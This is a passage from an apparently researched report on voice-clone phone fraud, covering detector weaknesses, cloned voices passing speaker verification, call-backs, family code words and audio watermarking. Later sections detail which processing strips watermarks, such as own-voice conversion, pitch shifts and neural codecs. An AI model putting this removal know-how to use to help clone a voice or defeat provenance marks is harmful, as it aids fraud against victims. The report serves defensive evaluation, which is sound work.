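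Zhou and Wang also tried to correct the detector with unlabelled recordings. The method that worked best on In-the-Wild treats the quarter of clips that the detector scored as most human as genuine, and the quarter it scored as most synthetic as fake. It reduced the share of genuine speech flagged as fake to 47.3%. On another collection, where 96% of the clips were fake, it made the detector accept every fake as genuine. On a phone line, it would probably make the detector flag genuine speech instead, because nearly every call is genuine and the method would start by treating a quarter of them as fake.

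### Attacks on voice authentication

When a bank identifies customers by voice, a clone has to pass a software check as well as convince people. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three open cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They tested the clones on the speaker verification model ECAPA-TDNN, with its threshold set to accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors.

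| Cloning system | Method | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

Two genuine recordings of the same person typically have a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, so raising the threshold enough to stop most of these clones would also reject many real customers. The model accepted even RVC's clones more than 4,000 times as often as ordinary impostors, because a strict threshold protects against people who happen to sound alike but not against software that copies the voice.

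The paper says that cloning can bypass "commercial speaker verification systems", but the researchers tested a research model they had trained themselves. A bank's product may do better or worse, and many banks also check the phone number or ask for a password. Twenty minutes of speech is easy to find for a podcaster but not for most bank customers, though this may not protect them. In *RVCBench*, under different test conditions, 85% of zero-shot clones made from short recordings passed verification.

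A bank can add a deepfake detector to its speaker verification. Hong and colleagues trained one, combining XLS-R and AASIST, on clones from the same three systems. Its EER was 0.83% on speakers absent from its training data. The EER rose to 24.84% on a set with fakes from eight generators not used in training, where the detector flagged about 39 of 157 genuine clips and missed about 42 of 169 fakes. That set is small, and most of its fakes came from systems that were closed or available only as demonstrations, whose developers may have published their best examples. A change of language probably explains little of the increase, because the detector's EER was only 3.5% and 4.6% on two English collections.

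Background noise was easier to deal with than new speech generators, because developers can simulate it in advance. When the speech had ten times as much energy as the noise, the EER was 16.24%, but training with simulated distortions reduced it to 2.55%.

Hong and colleagues also tested MP3 and OGG files and concluded that the detector would be reliable for phone banking. This conclusion is too strong because those files used at least 100 kilobits per second, while the landline and older mobile codecs in the Podonos telephone test use 8 to 64 and carry only the narrow telephone band.

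In *The Generalization Gap*, García Martínez-Echevarría, Palacios Hielscher and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 and found that the accuracy of all four fell close to chance on modern synthetic voices. They conclude that such detectors can offer at most partial protection against phone fraud. Hong and colleagues likewise recommend that banks never rely on the voice alone.

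### Where detection can run

The location of a detector determines which calls it can check and who gets access to the conversation.

| Location | What it can check | Main limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank call centre | Calls with the bank | The bank or its supplier processes customers' voices | Microsoft's acted calls; tests on clean clips |
| Phone network | Ordinary calls carried by the network | Analyses private conversations on a huge scale; cannot read encrypted app calls | No published field results |
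| Handset | Calls on that phone | Battery and processing power; restricted access to call audio | Laboratory tests on desktop hardware |
| Browser | Saved recordings, such as voicemails | Slow processor; short excerpt | Laboratory tests on files |

A bank is in the best position to use a detector because it knows what the caller is asking for, can check only the risky requests, and can hold a payment while staff investigate. But a bank's detector would not have received the audio of the Martinez call, because the criminal phoned the mother, not the bank.

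There is little independent evidence on call-centre products. Biometric Update's *Pindrop, Veridas raise biometric defenses against voice fraud* identifies Pindrop as the larger company recognised in the FTC's challenge. Pindrop says its product works in real time on telephone audio, and in a 2024 test by the US broadcaster NPR it was the only effective tool of several. On Podonos's clean clips in 2026, Pindrop wrongly flagged 6.2% of genuine speech, which would mean about 62,000 false alarms in the hypothetical example of a million calls. Veridas, a competitor, says its software needs only three seconds of audio, but the Biometric Update article cites no independent test of this.

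Some cloud services are also too slow for a live call. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* gives Reality Defender's processing time as 1.52 times the length of the audio, so the service would fall further behind the longer a call lasted. The figure for Pindrop is 0.076.

Detection in the phone network could protect people with old handsets or landlines without requiring them to install anything. Telecompaper's *Ribbon brings out network-level Call Trust Deepfake Detection* describes a new service for phone companies, businesses and government agencies. Customers are expected to begin laboratory trials in the first quarter of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it performs with real traffic. The rarity problem is also worst for a network that checks every call, because it has little information about what either person wants.

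If a detector runs on the phone, the call audio does not have to leave the device. Shi and colleagues' detector could plausibly run on a phone because it has only one to two million parameters and processes a clip in 0.10 to 0.38 times the clip's length. But they measured that speed on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The makers of phone operating systems also restrict other companies' access to call audio, so a detector may need the manufacturer's cooperation.

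In *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge*, Pascu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension for journalists who do not want to upload confidential recordings. It uses only the first 7 of the 24 main layers of XLS-R, which made it faster than the full model and more accurate on unfamiliar data. Its equal error rate (EER) averaged 8.4% across six collections, ranging from 3.4% to 17.2%. The extension needs 1 gigabyte of memory and takes 3.4 to 4.2 seconds to analyse the first five seconds of a file. It could check a suspicious voicemail, but it doesn't work on live calls and would miss a clone that starts after the first five seconds.

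### What an alarm should trigger

If only one alarm in 223 is correct, a bank cannot reasonably lock the account of everyone its detector flags. It can hold the payment and start a check that an honest customer will pass easily. That check takes staff time and inconveniences customers, so the number of false alarms matters even when each does little harm.

In the invented example, the detector misses 10 of the 100 clones, and an employee who takes the lack of an alarm as proof of identity may become less careful than before. The bank should therefore confirm requests for large or unusual payments whether or not the detector raises an alarm. The detector is then most useful for selecting additional calls to check.

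A warning needs to give a frightened relative an instruction, such as "hang up and call her", because a probability is of little use to them. The instruction can be hard to follow. Arshad reports that the Martinez caller asked Del Mastro whether anyone was with her and ordered her not to speak. Someone in that position can text the person whose voice may have been cloned, or show a shop assistant or bank clerk a note asking them to make the call.

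### Call-backs

In a call-back, the person who receives a request ends the call and dials a number they already had for the supposed caller. A number the caller supplies is useless, and so is the one shown on the screen, which criminals can fake. The method works even against a perfect clone because copying someone's voice does not give a criminal control of that person's phone. It can fail if the criminal has also taken over the phone number, or if the real person does not answer.

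The call also has to reach the person whose request is in doubt. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) describes a fraud at Fideuram, a private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo. Its chairman believed a fake request and told the finance department to make a series of transfers abroad. He would have confirmed the payments if the department had called him, so someone needed to contact the person being impersonated.

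Google has automated a form of call-back. When a saved contact calls and both people use the Phone by Google app, the caller's phone sends an encrypted confirmation, according to PhoneArena's *Google's June Android Drop is here*. If the confirmation is missing, the recipient's phone queries the saved contact's device and warns the recipient to hang up if that device is not making a call. Because this check does not analyse the voice, noise and new cloning tools do not affect it.

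This protects only against criminals who fake the number of a saved contact. The Martinez call came from an unknown number, so there would have been nothing to confirm. eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Android Fake Call Detection to Fight AI Voice Scams* reports that Google built the feature on RCS, a messaging standard, so that other manufacturers can adopt it. Google also describes a related feature for banks. When a call seems to come from a bank, Android checks with the bank's app and ends the call if the app replies that the bank is not calling. The bank has to take part, and the customer must have installed the app and signed in.

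### Code words and live challenges

A family code word is a secret that relatives agree on in advance and ask for when a call seems suspicious. Cloning software can produce any word in the daughter's voice, but the criminal has to know the code word. Kimberly Hyun, who studies how voices persuade people, recommends having a code word in Arshad's article because people tend to lower their guard when a voice resembles one they know.

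A family's code word should not be a pet's name or anything else a stranger could find online. The family should also agree to treat a failure to answer as a wrong answer, since a caller posing as a kidnapper can say that the victim is too upset to talk. A code word costs nothing and works on any phone, but people have to remember it while they are frightened. They should replace it after using it on a suspicious call, because the caller has heard it.

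If a family has no code word, a relative can ask the caller a question that only the real person could answer, such as what the two of them ate at their last dinner together. A criminal playing clips prepared in advance cannot answer, and one using live voice conversion can reply in the right voice but has to guess.

Researchers have also designed live challenges for callers who share no secret with the recipient. Most still depend on judging how the caller sounds. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposes asking the caller to do a task that voice generators are known to do badly, then comparing the result with recordings of other people doing the same task. In *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), the caller might have to knock three times while giving their name. Software checks whether the response arrives in time, sounds real and completes the task, and whether the voice still belongs to the same person. *PITCH*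 (2024) uses challenges to help detect live voice conversion.

The timing and task checks do not depend on how human the voice sounds, so they should still stop a prepared clip. The other two can become outdated like any deepfake detector, because a task that generators do badly may become easy for them within a year.

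## How synthesizer output is watermarked

Watermarking can keep working as speech generators improve, whereas deepfake detectors, which rely on flaws in synthetic speech, can become obsolete. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, compared the two approaches on speech from Voicebox, one of Meta's generators. A classifier perfectly separated Voicebox's output from untouched human recordings, but its accuracy dropped to between 70% and 91% when the researchers first passed the human recordings through a vocoder, which leaves traces similar to a generator's. The reader for their watermark, AudioSeal, classified every clip correctly. Unlike a deepfake detector, it had the advantage that the researchers had marked all the Voicebox speech themselves.

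### Training the embedder and the reader together

Older watermarks used hand-written rules, such as adding faint echoes to encode a message. Most newer watermarks use two neural networks, an embedder that adds the mark and a reader that recovers it. Developers train the two networks together on thousands of hours of audio.

Each training step starts with a clip x and a random message m of k bits. The embedder W computes a quiet signal w = W(x, m) and adds it to the clip. A randomly chosen distortion T, such as noise, filtering, compression or a change of speed, then damages the result as ordinary handling might. The reader R receives only the damaged audio and estimates, for each bit, the probability that it is a 1. Training adjusts both networks to

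minimise λ₁ · Q(x, x + w) + λ₂ · B(m, R(T(x + w))),

averaged over many clips, messages and distortions. Q measures how different the marked clip sounds from the original, B measures how badly the reader recovered the message, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each matters.

The usual choice for B is cross-entropy. If rᵢ is the reader's estimate for bit mᵢ, then

B = −(1/k) · Σ [mᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)].

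For a bit that is 1, the loss is 0.11 if the detector estimates the probability of a 1 as 0.9, 0.69 if it estimates 0.5, and 2.30 if it estimates 0.1. The audio-quality term, Q, varies more between methods. AudioSeal's version penalises the size of the added signal, the change in the mel spectrogram, and any difference that a third network can learn to detect between marked and unmarked audio. It also penalises a mark that is loud compared with the speech in the same frequency band at the same moment.

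Watermarking is easier than making a protective perturbation, which has to disrupt a cloning model that somebody else built. With a watermark, the same developer controls the embedder and the detector and trains them together. Training is slow but happens only once. After training, AudioSeal's embedder took an average of 7 milliseconds on a graphics processor to mark clips of one to ten seconds.

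Making a watermark survive distortion still conflicts with keeping it inaudible. In *WavMark*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that their networks learned poorly when training began with every distortion and a strict limit on audible change. They therefore trained the networks first to pass messages through undamaged audio, then added ten kinds of distortion, and finally multiplied the penalty for changing the audio by 100.

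Compression complicates training because software cannot compute a gradient through an MP3 encoder. *SilentCipher* (Singh, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024) computes the gradient as if the encoder had changed nothing. The same shortcut failed against cleaning in *De-AntiFake*, but it works here, probably because the watermark reader can also adapt to the damage. Without compression in training, the share of messages recovered from MP3 files fell from 100% to zero.

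A poor choice of training distortions can also make a watermark hard to detect in unaltered audio. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, trained one model only on clips that had passed through the neural codec EnCodec. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unmarked clips, its detector found the watermark in 99.7% of marked clips that had been through EnCodec but in only 21% of unaltered marked clips. Developers can avoid this by leaving many training clips undistorted.

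### Presence marks and message marks

The simplest watermarks, such as Juvela's, carry no message, and their detectors report only whether the mark is present. Developers train these detectors to minimize errors in detecting the mark instead of errors in recovering a message, and include unmarked clips so that the detectors learn to give them low scores.

A watermark that carries a message can also identify the service, model version or customer account behind a clip. A 16-bit message has 65,536 possible values. The message is usually a number, and the company that runs the service keeps the list linking it to an account, so an investigator who finds a marked clip still needs the company's help to learn who made it.

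A watermark reader that only recovers messages outputs bits for any audio, including a recording of a real person, so the user has to decide whether those bits match a known message closely enough to indicate a watermark. AudioSeal avoids this with a separate output for whether a watermark is present, alongside 16 optional outputs for the message.

### The chance of a false match

Suppose a service uses one 16-bit message, and the reader's output on unmarked audio is random, with each bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chance that all 16 bits match is

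(1/2)¹⁶ = 1/65,536.

Requiring a perfect match would miss marked clips in which compression or noise had flipped a bit or two, so a service may accept 14 matching bits. There is one way to match all 16, there are 16 ways to get exactly one bit wrong and 120 ways to get two wrong. The chance of a false match becomes

(1 + 16 + 120)/65,536 = 137/65,536 ≈ 0.2%.

In a million unmarked clips, the strict rule would produce about 15 false matches and the tolerant one about 2,090. False matches also increase with the number of messages the reader checks for. If it accepted at least 14 matching bits for any of 100 randomly chosen messages, about 19% of unmarked clips would match at least one.

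Real readers do not produce random bits from unmarked audio. San Roman and colleagues ran WavMark's reader on 10,000 genuine recordings and found that its raw scores centred on 0.38 instead of the expected 0.5. The reader therefore produced 0 more often than 1, so a message of mostly zeros matched far more often than the formula predicts. If each bit had a 70% chance of being 0, an all-zero message would match in at least 14 of 16 places in about 10% of unmarked clips, roughly 50 times the predicted rate. Services therefore have to measure false matches on real speech. AudioSeal's presence output made no mistakes on two collections of speech and wrongly flagged 0.11% of clips from a collection of general sounds.

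Recovering the right message is harder than detecting the mark. San Roman and colleagues simulated 10,000 model versions, each with its own 16-bit message, and edited the marked clips in various ways. AudioSeal found the mark and identified the right version for 56% of the clips. Among the clips in which it found a mark, it identified the wrong version for 12%. Sixteen bits are too few for 10,000 versions because each random message has, on average, more than two others that differ from it by a single bit, so one misread bit can lead to the wrong version.

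### Five ways to place the signal

**AudioSeal** can locate marked passages within a longer recording. San Roman and colleagues replaced random stretches of each marked training clip with the original audio, silence or another recording, and trained the detector to label every sample (1/16,000 of a second) as marked or unmarked. They then tested AudioSeal and WavMark on ten-second clips that each contained one marked second. The score was the length shared by the true and reported passages, divided by the total length covered by either. AudioSeal scored 0.99 and WavMark 0.35. However, an appendix lists AudioSeal's score as only 0.80, which would correspond, for example, to reporting 1.25 seconds where one second was marked.

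Even the lower score would be enough to find a brief cloned voice in a long call like the one in Martinez. The user would have to check the sample-by-sample output, because AudioSeal by default averages the scores over the whole recording and flags it only if the average is above 0.5. A recording that is one-tenth watermarked would average only about 0.1.

**WavMark** uses a single invertible network, which embeds the message when run forwards and recovers it when run backwards. It stores 32 bits in each second of audio. Usually, ten of these form a fixed pattern that shows where a mark begins, and the other 22 carry the message. Because the starting point is unknown, the detector tries a new position every twentieth of a second until it finds the pattern. Unmarked audio usually has no match, so the detector tries every position, which took 1.7 seconds per clip in San Roman and colleagues'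 test, compared with 3 milliseconds for AudioSeal. Trying many positions also makes a false match more likely. A ten-second clip has 181 starting positions, and if the results were random and independent, about 16% of unmarked clips would contain the ten-bit pattern somewhere.

**Timbre**, introduced in *Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), is designed instead to mark a person's own recordings before release, so that a model trained on them would reproduce the mark in the cloned speech. The embedder changes the strength of different frequencies and repeats the same message, ten bits by default, at every moment of the recording. The decoder averages over time, so cutting the recording or changing the words does not remove the message. Training replaces ordinary distortions with steps that imitate cloning software: evening out the volume,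 reducing the sound to a mel spectrogram and rebuilding a waveform from it.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the watermark reader recovered at least 99% of the bits from speech generated by three text-to-speech models trained on marked recordings. For models trained on unmarked recordings, it recovered 52% to 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Because the models were trained on a whole collection of marked speech, the result does not show that a zero-shot cloner would copy the mark from a few seconds of it.

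**SilentCipher** builds inaudibility into the embedder's design. The mark can only weaken frequencies already present in the sound. The user chooses how far the mark must stay below the recording, and the software scales the mark to fit. Because that setting fixes the mark's strength, Singh and colleagues could drop Q from the objective and train only for message recovery. In their tests, the mark averaged 47 decibels below the recording, or about one 50,000th of its energy. A version for audio at 44,100 samples per second suits professional recordings, whereas WavMark and AudioSeal work at 16,000.

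Resemble AI's **PerTh** also hides its message below the threshold of hearing, according to *The Watermark Shortcut* (Müller and Debus, 2026). Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI. PerTh stands out because many people use it without choosing to. Chatterbox, the company's freely downloadable speech generator, adds it to every clip by default.

### Marks built into the codec

All five methods can mark a finished recording, whatever produced it, so a company that runs several generators can use one marking step for all of them before sending speech to the customer. But a mark added at the end is a small change to the speech that a neural codec may discard.

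Some newer methods put the watermark in a neural codec's representation of the speech. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) adds a 16-bit message to each of the eight layers of codes in the SpeechTokenizer codec before the decoder turns them into sound. After six kinds of neural compression, NeuMark recovered an average of 91% of the bits, compared with 61% for AudioSeal.

The disadvantage is that existing audio has to pass through the codec to be marked, which can reduce its quality. Wu and colleagues measured this with PESQ, a software rating of speech quality that goes up to about 4.5. Compared with the original recordings, the output of TraceableSpeech, an earlier method of this type, scored 2.50, while AudioSeal's scored 4.43. TraceableSpeech scored 4.24 when its output was compared with the codec's unmarked output, so the codec caused most of the damage. A generator that already uses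 that codec to produce speech would lose little quality by adding the mark.

Juvela retrained only the decoder of DAC, a neural codec, so that all the audio it produces carries a presence mark. DAC's codes keep their meaning, so a speech generator that outputs them could switch to the marking decoder without retraining.

### Capacity, inaudibility and robustness

A longer message spreads the same faint signal over more bits, so each bit is easier to damage. Developers can strengthen the mark to compensate, but then people may hear it. Chen and colleagues trained versions of WavMark with three capacities and measured the share of bits misread, averaged over undamaged audio and ten kinds of distortion.

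| Bits per second | Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits misread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.7 dB | 0.08% |
| 9 | 31.2 dB | 0.12% |
| 32 | 38.6 dB | 2.35% |

The 32-bit version made far more errors than the other two, partly because of its higher capacity and partly because its mark was the quietest. The researchers had relaxed the limit on audible change for the other two. At an error rate of 2.35%, fewer than half of the one-second segments would give a completely correct 32-bit message if errors were independent.

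WavMark repeats its message about once a second, which lowered the error rate to about 0.5% in clips of 10 to 20 seconds. Short clips don't get this benefit, and the cloned part of a scam call may last only a few seconds.

Strengthening a watermark can sometimes reduce sound quality very little. In *Productionizing Audio Watermarking for Short-Form Video*, Kokkinis, Koutsaidis and colleagues tested a watermark for Meta's video services at three strengths. The watermark reader was right 73.5% of the time at a quarter of full strength, 90.5% at half strength and 99.5% at full strength, while predicted sound quality fell only from 4.60 to 4.59 out of 5. Software produced those quality scores, however, and trained listeners can be much more critical.

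Singh and colleagues asked audio engineers whether they could hear a difference between marked and original recordings. The engineers always heard WavMark's mark but never heard SilentCipher's or that of Audiowmark, an older rule-based method whose mark was stronger than WavMark's. A mark's position in the sound can therefore matter more than its strength. The 26 ordinary listeners in Juvela's online test were less demanding, and rated speech marked by AudioSeal or WavMark about as good as the originals. Nobody would notice either mark on a phone call, though engineers' standards matter for a music studio.

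Codec-based marks also lose audio quality as they become more robust. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, trained a 32-bit mark with increasing exposure to EnCodec. The share of bits recovered after EnCodec compression rose from 78.8% to 95.6% and then 97.1%, while the PESQ score for speech quality fell from 3.73 to 3.51 and then 3.43. Even at 97.1%, only about 39% of messages would arrive without an error if errors were independent, so a practical system would need to use some of the 32 bits for error correction.

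### Which services mark their speech

Google marks all audio output from its Gemini models with SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, according to *Gemini 2.5’s native audio capabilities* (2025).

ElevenLabs started much later and now uses SynthID too. It began with text-to-speech by free users, as Fletcher announced in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* lists "select paid features" as also watermarked and describes an extension to all subscriptions and audio products during July 2026. Audio the company generated before June 2026 has no watermark. ElevenLabs also says that speech from other companies' models on its platform is generally unmarked.

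Fletcher writes that SynthID's watermark survives trimming, compression and speed changes, and that nobody can copy it onto audio from elsewhere. He also reports a high detection rate and a low false positive rate but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot compare SynthID with the published methods.

OpenAI used an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its earlier voice-cloning model, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance*. It introduced SynthID for images first, and its developer guide, *Content provenance*, now lists SynthID as a signal that OpenAI's checking tool checks for in both images and audio.

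A criminal can avoid all these marks by using one of the many free generators that add none, or by disabling the marking step in an open model.

### Who can read a mark

A watermark helps someone who receives a suspicious voicemail only if they can have the recording checked for it. Companies can publish the detection software, offer a website that runs it, or keep it for their own staff.

AudioSeal, WavMark, SilentCipher and PerTh all have openly available implementations, so anyone can check a file for these watermarks on their own computer. A bank could build a detector into its call centre without sending customers' voices to another company. But San Roman and colleagues advise services to keep the detector's parameters secret, because an attacker who has them can alter a clip step by step until the watermark disappears. A service that follows this advice can still use AudioSeal's published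 code to train a private watermark generator and detector.

ElevenLabs, Google and OpenAI let people check files for watermarks without giving them the detection software. This keeps the software's parameters secret, but users can still upload altered versions of a clip and see which ones escape detection. ElevenLabs' tool is free but requires an account. It searches for a watermark first. If it finds none, ElevenLabs says, it uses an older classifier that recognises speech from the company's earlier models. A positive result can therefore come from a watermark or from the classifier's estimate, and the estimate is weaker evidence.

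Companies can use the same watermarking technology without being able to detect each other's watermarks. According to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated by ElevenLabs?*, Google's checking tools cannot yet recognise the SynthID watermarks in ElevenLabs' speech. OpenAI's checking page looks only for signals from OpenAI's own tools. Someone with a suspicious voicemail would have to upload it to each company in turn, and a phone network would need an agreement with each company to check calls automatically.

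If a detector with a low false positive rate finds a service's watermark in a clip, the clip very probably came from that service, unless somebody forged the mark. The clip may still be legitimate, since people who have lost their voices also use these services. The recipient learns much less if the detector finds nothing. According to OpenAI's guide, the company's models may still have produced the file if the watermark has degraded, or if the file came from an older model or was made before OpenAI added watermarks. Another company's model may also have produced it.

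Suppose people submit 200 suspicious voicemails, of which 100 are clones. Thirty of the clones come from services that watermark their output, and the detector finds the watermark in 27 of them. Of the remaining 173 voicemails, 73 are clones, so failing to find a watermark only lowers the chance that a voicemail is a clone from 50% to 42%.

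## How watermarks are lost, forged or never applied

Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, a study for the European Commission, that when a watermark reader finds nothing, current methods do not show whether the mark was lost or never added. A reader can also find a mark on speech that no generator produced. This failure has received much less attention because, as Serra and colleagues note, researchers usually test watermarks only against removal.

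### Which processing destroys a mark

AudioMarkBench, a 2024 benchmark, tested three watermarks on two collections of speech under 15 kinds of attack. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 watermarking schemes and tested nine of them, all with public code, against 22 kinds of processing in 109 configurations. None of the nine survived all of the processing.

They measured the share of message bits that the watermark reader recovers, where guessing would give 50%. For digital editing, they counted only processing that kept the sound at 3 or above on ViSQOL, a software rating of sound quality with a maximum of 5.

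| Processing | Bits recovered |
|---|---|
| Change of pitch | Under 60% for all nine schemes |
| Change of speed | Under 50% for most; over 80% for Timbre, WavMark and Patchwork |
| Removal of low frequencies | Over 80% for most |
| Removal of high frequencies | Under 60% for many; over 80% for AudioSeal, Timbre and two older schemes |
| Re-recording from 0.5 metres | About 50% for all but WavMark and Timbre |
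| Re-recording from 5 metres | Too few for any scheme to pass |
| Voice conversion | About 50% for every scheme tested |

The pitch result is the most worrying of the digital ones, because the audio could still score above 4 for quality on ViSQOL. But ViSQOL does not measure whether a relative would recognise the voice, and a large pitch change would make that harder. The re-recording results are rough, since Wen and colleagues used only five clips per scheme.

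Timbre did best overall, partly because it repeats its message constantly, but it alters the sound more than AudioSeal does. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, speech marked with Timbre scored 3.86 on the PESQ quality scale, compared with 4.43 for AudioSeal.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a speaker's own mark carries over into a clone. Timbre's inventors had shown that their mark does when someone trains a model on marked recordings, and the new tests confirmed this, recovering nearly all the bits. But when the researchers gave a zero-shot cloner a marked reference recording, recovery fell to chance for Timbre as well. A person who marks their videos with Timbre therefore cannot count on finding the mark in a clone made from a short clip. *LambdaMark* (2026) describes a watermark meant to carry over from protected speech into a model's output, a property called radioactivity.

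Ordinary compression is a smaller problem for the better schemes. In Juvela's tests, AudioSeal detected every watermark after MP3 compression at 32 kilobits per second, with its threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked clips. Serra and colleagues recall that the traditional aim of watermarking was to "Keep Honest People Honest", and conclude that watermarks can withstand accidental damage and low-effort attempts to remove them.

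### Converting a voice into itself

*Self Voice Conversion as an Attack against Neural Audio Watermarking* (Özer, Ge and colleagues, January 2026) tests whether watermarks survive voice conversion that targets the voice already in the recording. The researchers marked audiobook speech with five schemes, then ran it through two voice converters and, for comparison, four vocoders. The table shows the share of watermark bits that the decoders recovered, with a range where the converters or vocoders differed.

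| Processing | Older rule-based scheme | AudioSeal | Timbre | WMCodec | VoiceMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Noise, resampling and compression | 60% | 97% | 96% | 97% | 78% |
| Vocoder | 50% | 51–52% | 81–99% | 46–48% | 95–98% |
| Own-voice conversion | 50–51% | 50% | 50–51% | 46–50% | 50% |

Own-voice conversion made the watermarks from every scheme unrecoverable, including those from VoiceMark, which its developers had designed to survive zero-shot cloning and whose watermarks had survived the vocoders almost intact.

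The speech itself changed little. Recognition software got 11.5% and 12.0% of words wrong after the two conversions, compared with 11.4% before. Predicted quality was 3.94 and 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.15. Similarity to the original speaker was 0.86 and 0.75, far above the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.419 that the studies of protective perturbation used with the same verification model. Wen and colleagues had also reported that AI processing preserves quality, but their evidence was weaker. PESQ scores in their voice conversion tests fell from about 4.2 to between 1.1 and 2.3. PESQ compares the result closely with the original sound, so it may understate the quality of rebuilt speech.

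Özer and colleagues measured only message recovery and did not report whether AudioSeal's separate output for the presence of a mark still worked. They used software to judge the speech and did not run a listening test. A scammer needs lower speech quality than these scores suggest, though, because a frightened relative on the phone will accept a rough voice.

### Why rebuilt speech loses the mark

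A recording with 24,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample uses 384,000 bits per second. Mimi, a recent neural codec, encodes the same speech in 1,100 bits per second, about 350 times fewer. It can do this only by leaving out nearly everything that listeners would not miss.

Much of the loss comes from rounding. Suppose a codec stores one feature of the sound to the nearest whole number, and the watermark raises that feature from 3.2 to 3.3. The codec stores 3 either way, so the speech it rebuilds is the same with or without the mark. The mark changes the stored number only when it pushes a value across a rounding boundary, for example from 3.4 to 3.6. Real codecs round whole lists of numbers to the nearest entry in a learned table, and many then describe the remaining error with a second table, a third and so on. The fewer tables a codec uses, the more likely it is to discard a faint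 mark along with the error that remains.

Developers train watermark embedders to hide the mark where people can't hear it. They train codecs to use their few bits on what people can hear, so better compression tends to remove more of the mark.

Rather than rounding in this way, the converters that Özer and colleagues used describe speech by its words, the speaker's voice and sometimes the pitch, then generate a new sound wave from that description. The description leaves out an inaudible mark. A vocoder instead starts from acoustic detail in which some of the mark may remain, which probably explains why Timbre and VoiceMark survived that test.

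Watermarks can also be lost unintentionally. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) reports that calls, video meetings and online platforms routinely put speech through codecs and noise suppression. The loss of a mark is therefore not evidence that somebody removed it deliberately.

### Marks built to survive neural codecs

Researchers have responded by placing the watermark in the parts of speech that codecs keep, or by training with neural codecs. Juvela's November 2026 study compares watermarking models that are identical except for the codecs used in training, and shows that the choice of codec matters a great deal. The table gives the share of watermarked clips that the detector found when it flagged 1% of unmarked ones.

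| Processing | Trained with EnCodec | Trained with Mimi and SNAC | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbit/s | 99.7% | 97.9% | 62.7% |
| DAC | 6.8% | 98.0% | 100% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.2% | 62.6% | 2.2% |
| Mimi | 1.1% | 83.6% | 1.3% |
| SNAC | 0.9% | 80.0% | 1.0% |
| NanoCodec | 1.9% | 77.2% | 0.9% |
| Three random neural codecs in a row | 5.0% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| MP3, 32 kbit/s | 8.6% | 87.2% | 100% |
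| Removal of frequencies above 4 kHz | 3.6% | 69.4% | 100% |
| Reverberation | 3.0% | 25.4% | 81.7% |

When the model was trained with EnCodec, its watermark survived EnCodec and almost nothing else. Training with Mimi and SNAC, which both use only about 1,000 bits per second, also protected the watermark well against codecs not used in training. A plausible reason is that codecs with such low bitrates force the model to put the watermark in essential parts of the speech.

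Listeners hardly noticed this mark. On a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means no difference from the original, 26 people gave it an average of −0.09, well within the margin of error. But removing the high frequencies, much as a phone line does, hid about 30% of the new marks and none of AudioSeal's. Part of this difference comes from training, since AudioSeal was trained with many kinds of ordinary processing and Juvela's models only with neural codecs. Juvela proposes combining the two approaches. The study did not test the new mark against vocoders or noise suppression.

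NeuMark, the codec-based watermark from September 2026, has a large advantage over AudioSeal, but Wu and colleagues also tested VoiceMark, which came much closer.

| Processing | NeuMark | VoiceMark | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 12 kbit/s | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| EnCodec, 3 kbit/s | 92% | 90% | 53% |
| DAC, 16 kHz | 100% | 97% | 31% |
| WavTokenizer | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| Change of speed | 82% | 62% | 52% |

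These figures are shares of bits recovered, so every scheme failed against WavTokenizer. That codec uses a single table where others use several, which leaves almost no room for a mark. NeuMark also lowers sound quality considerably. Wu and colleagues compared its output with the original recordings and measured a PESQ score of 2.32. A version trained to match the codec's own output scored 2.50 but recovered an average of 87% of bits after neural compression, instead of 91%.

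Testing a watermark only against codecs can miss other ways it fails. VoiceMark recovered at least 90% of bits after every codec here except WavTokenizer, but own-voice conversion reduced its bit recovery to chance. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Juvela tested their new marks against voice conversion, so it is unknown whether those marks would do better.

Small changes in conditions, such as a lower sample rate, can also affect whether a watermark survives. The codec-based watermark by Hu and colleagues kept at least 95.6% of its bits after EnCodec when the audio had 24,000 samples per second. When they first reduced the audio to 16,000 samples per second, recovery fell almost to chance for every version they trained.

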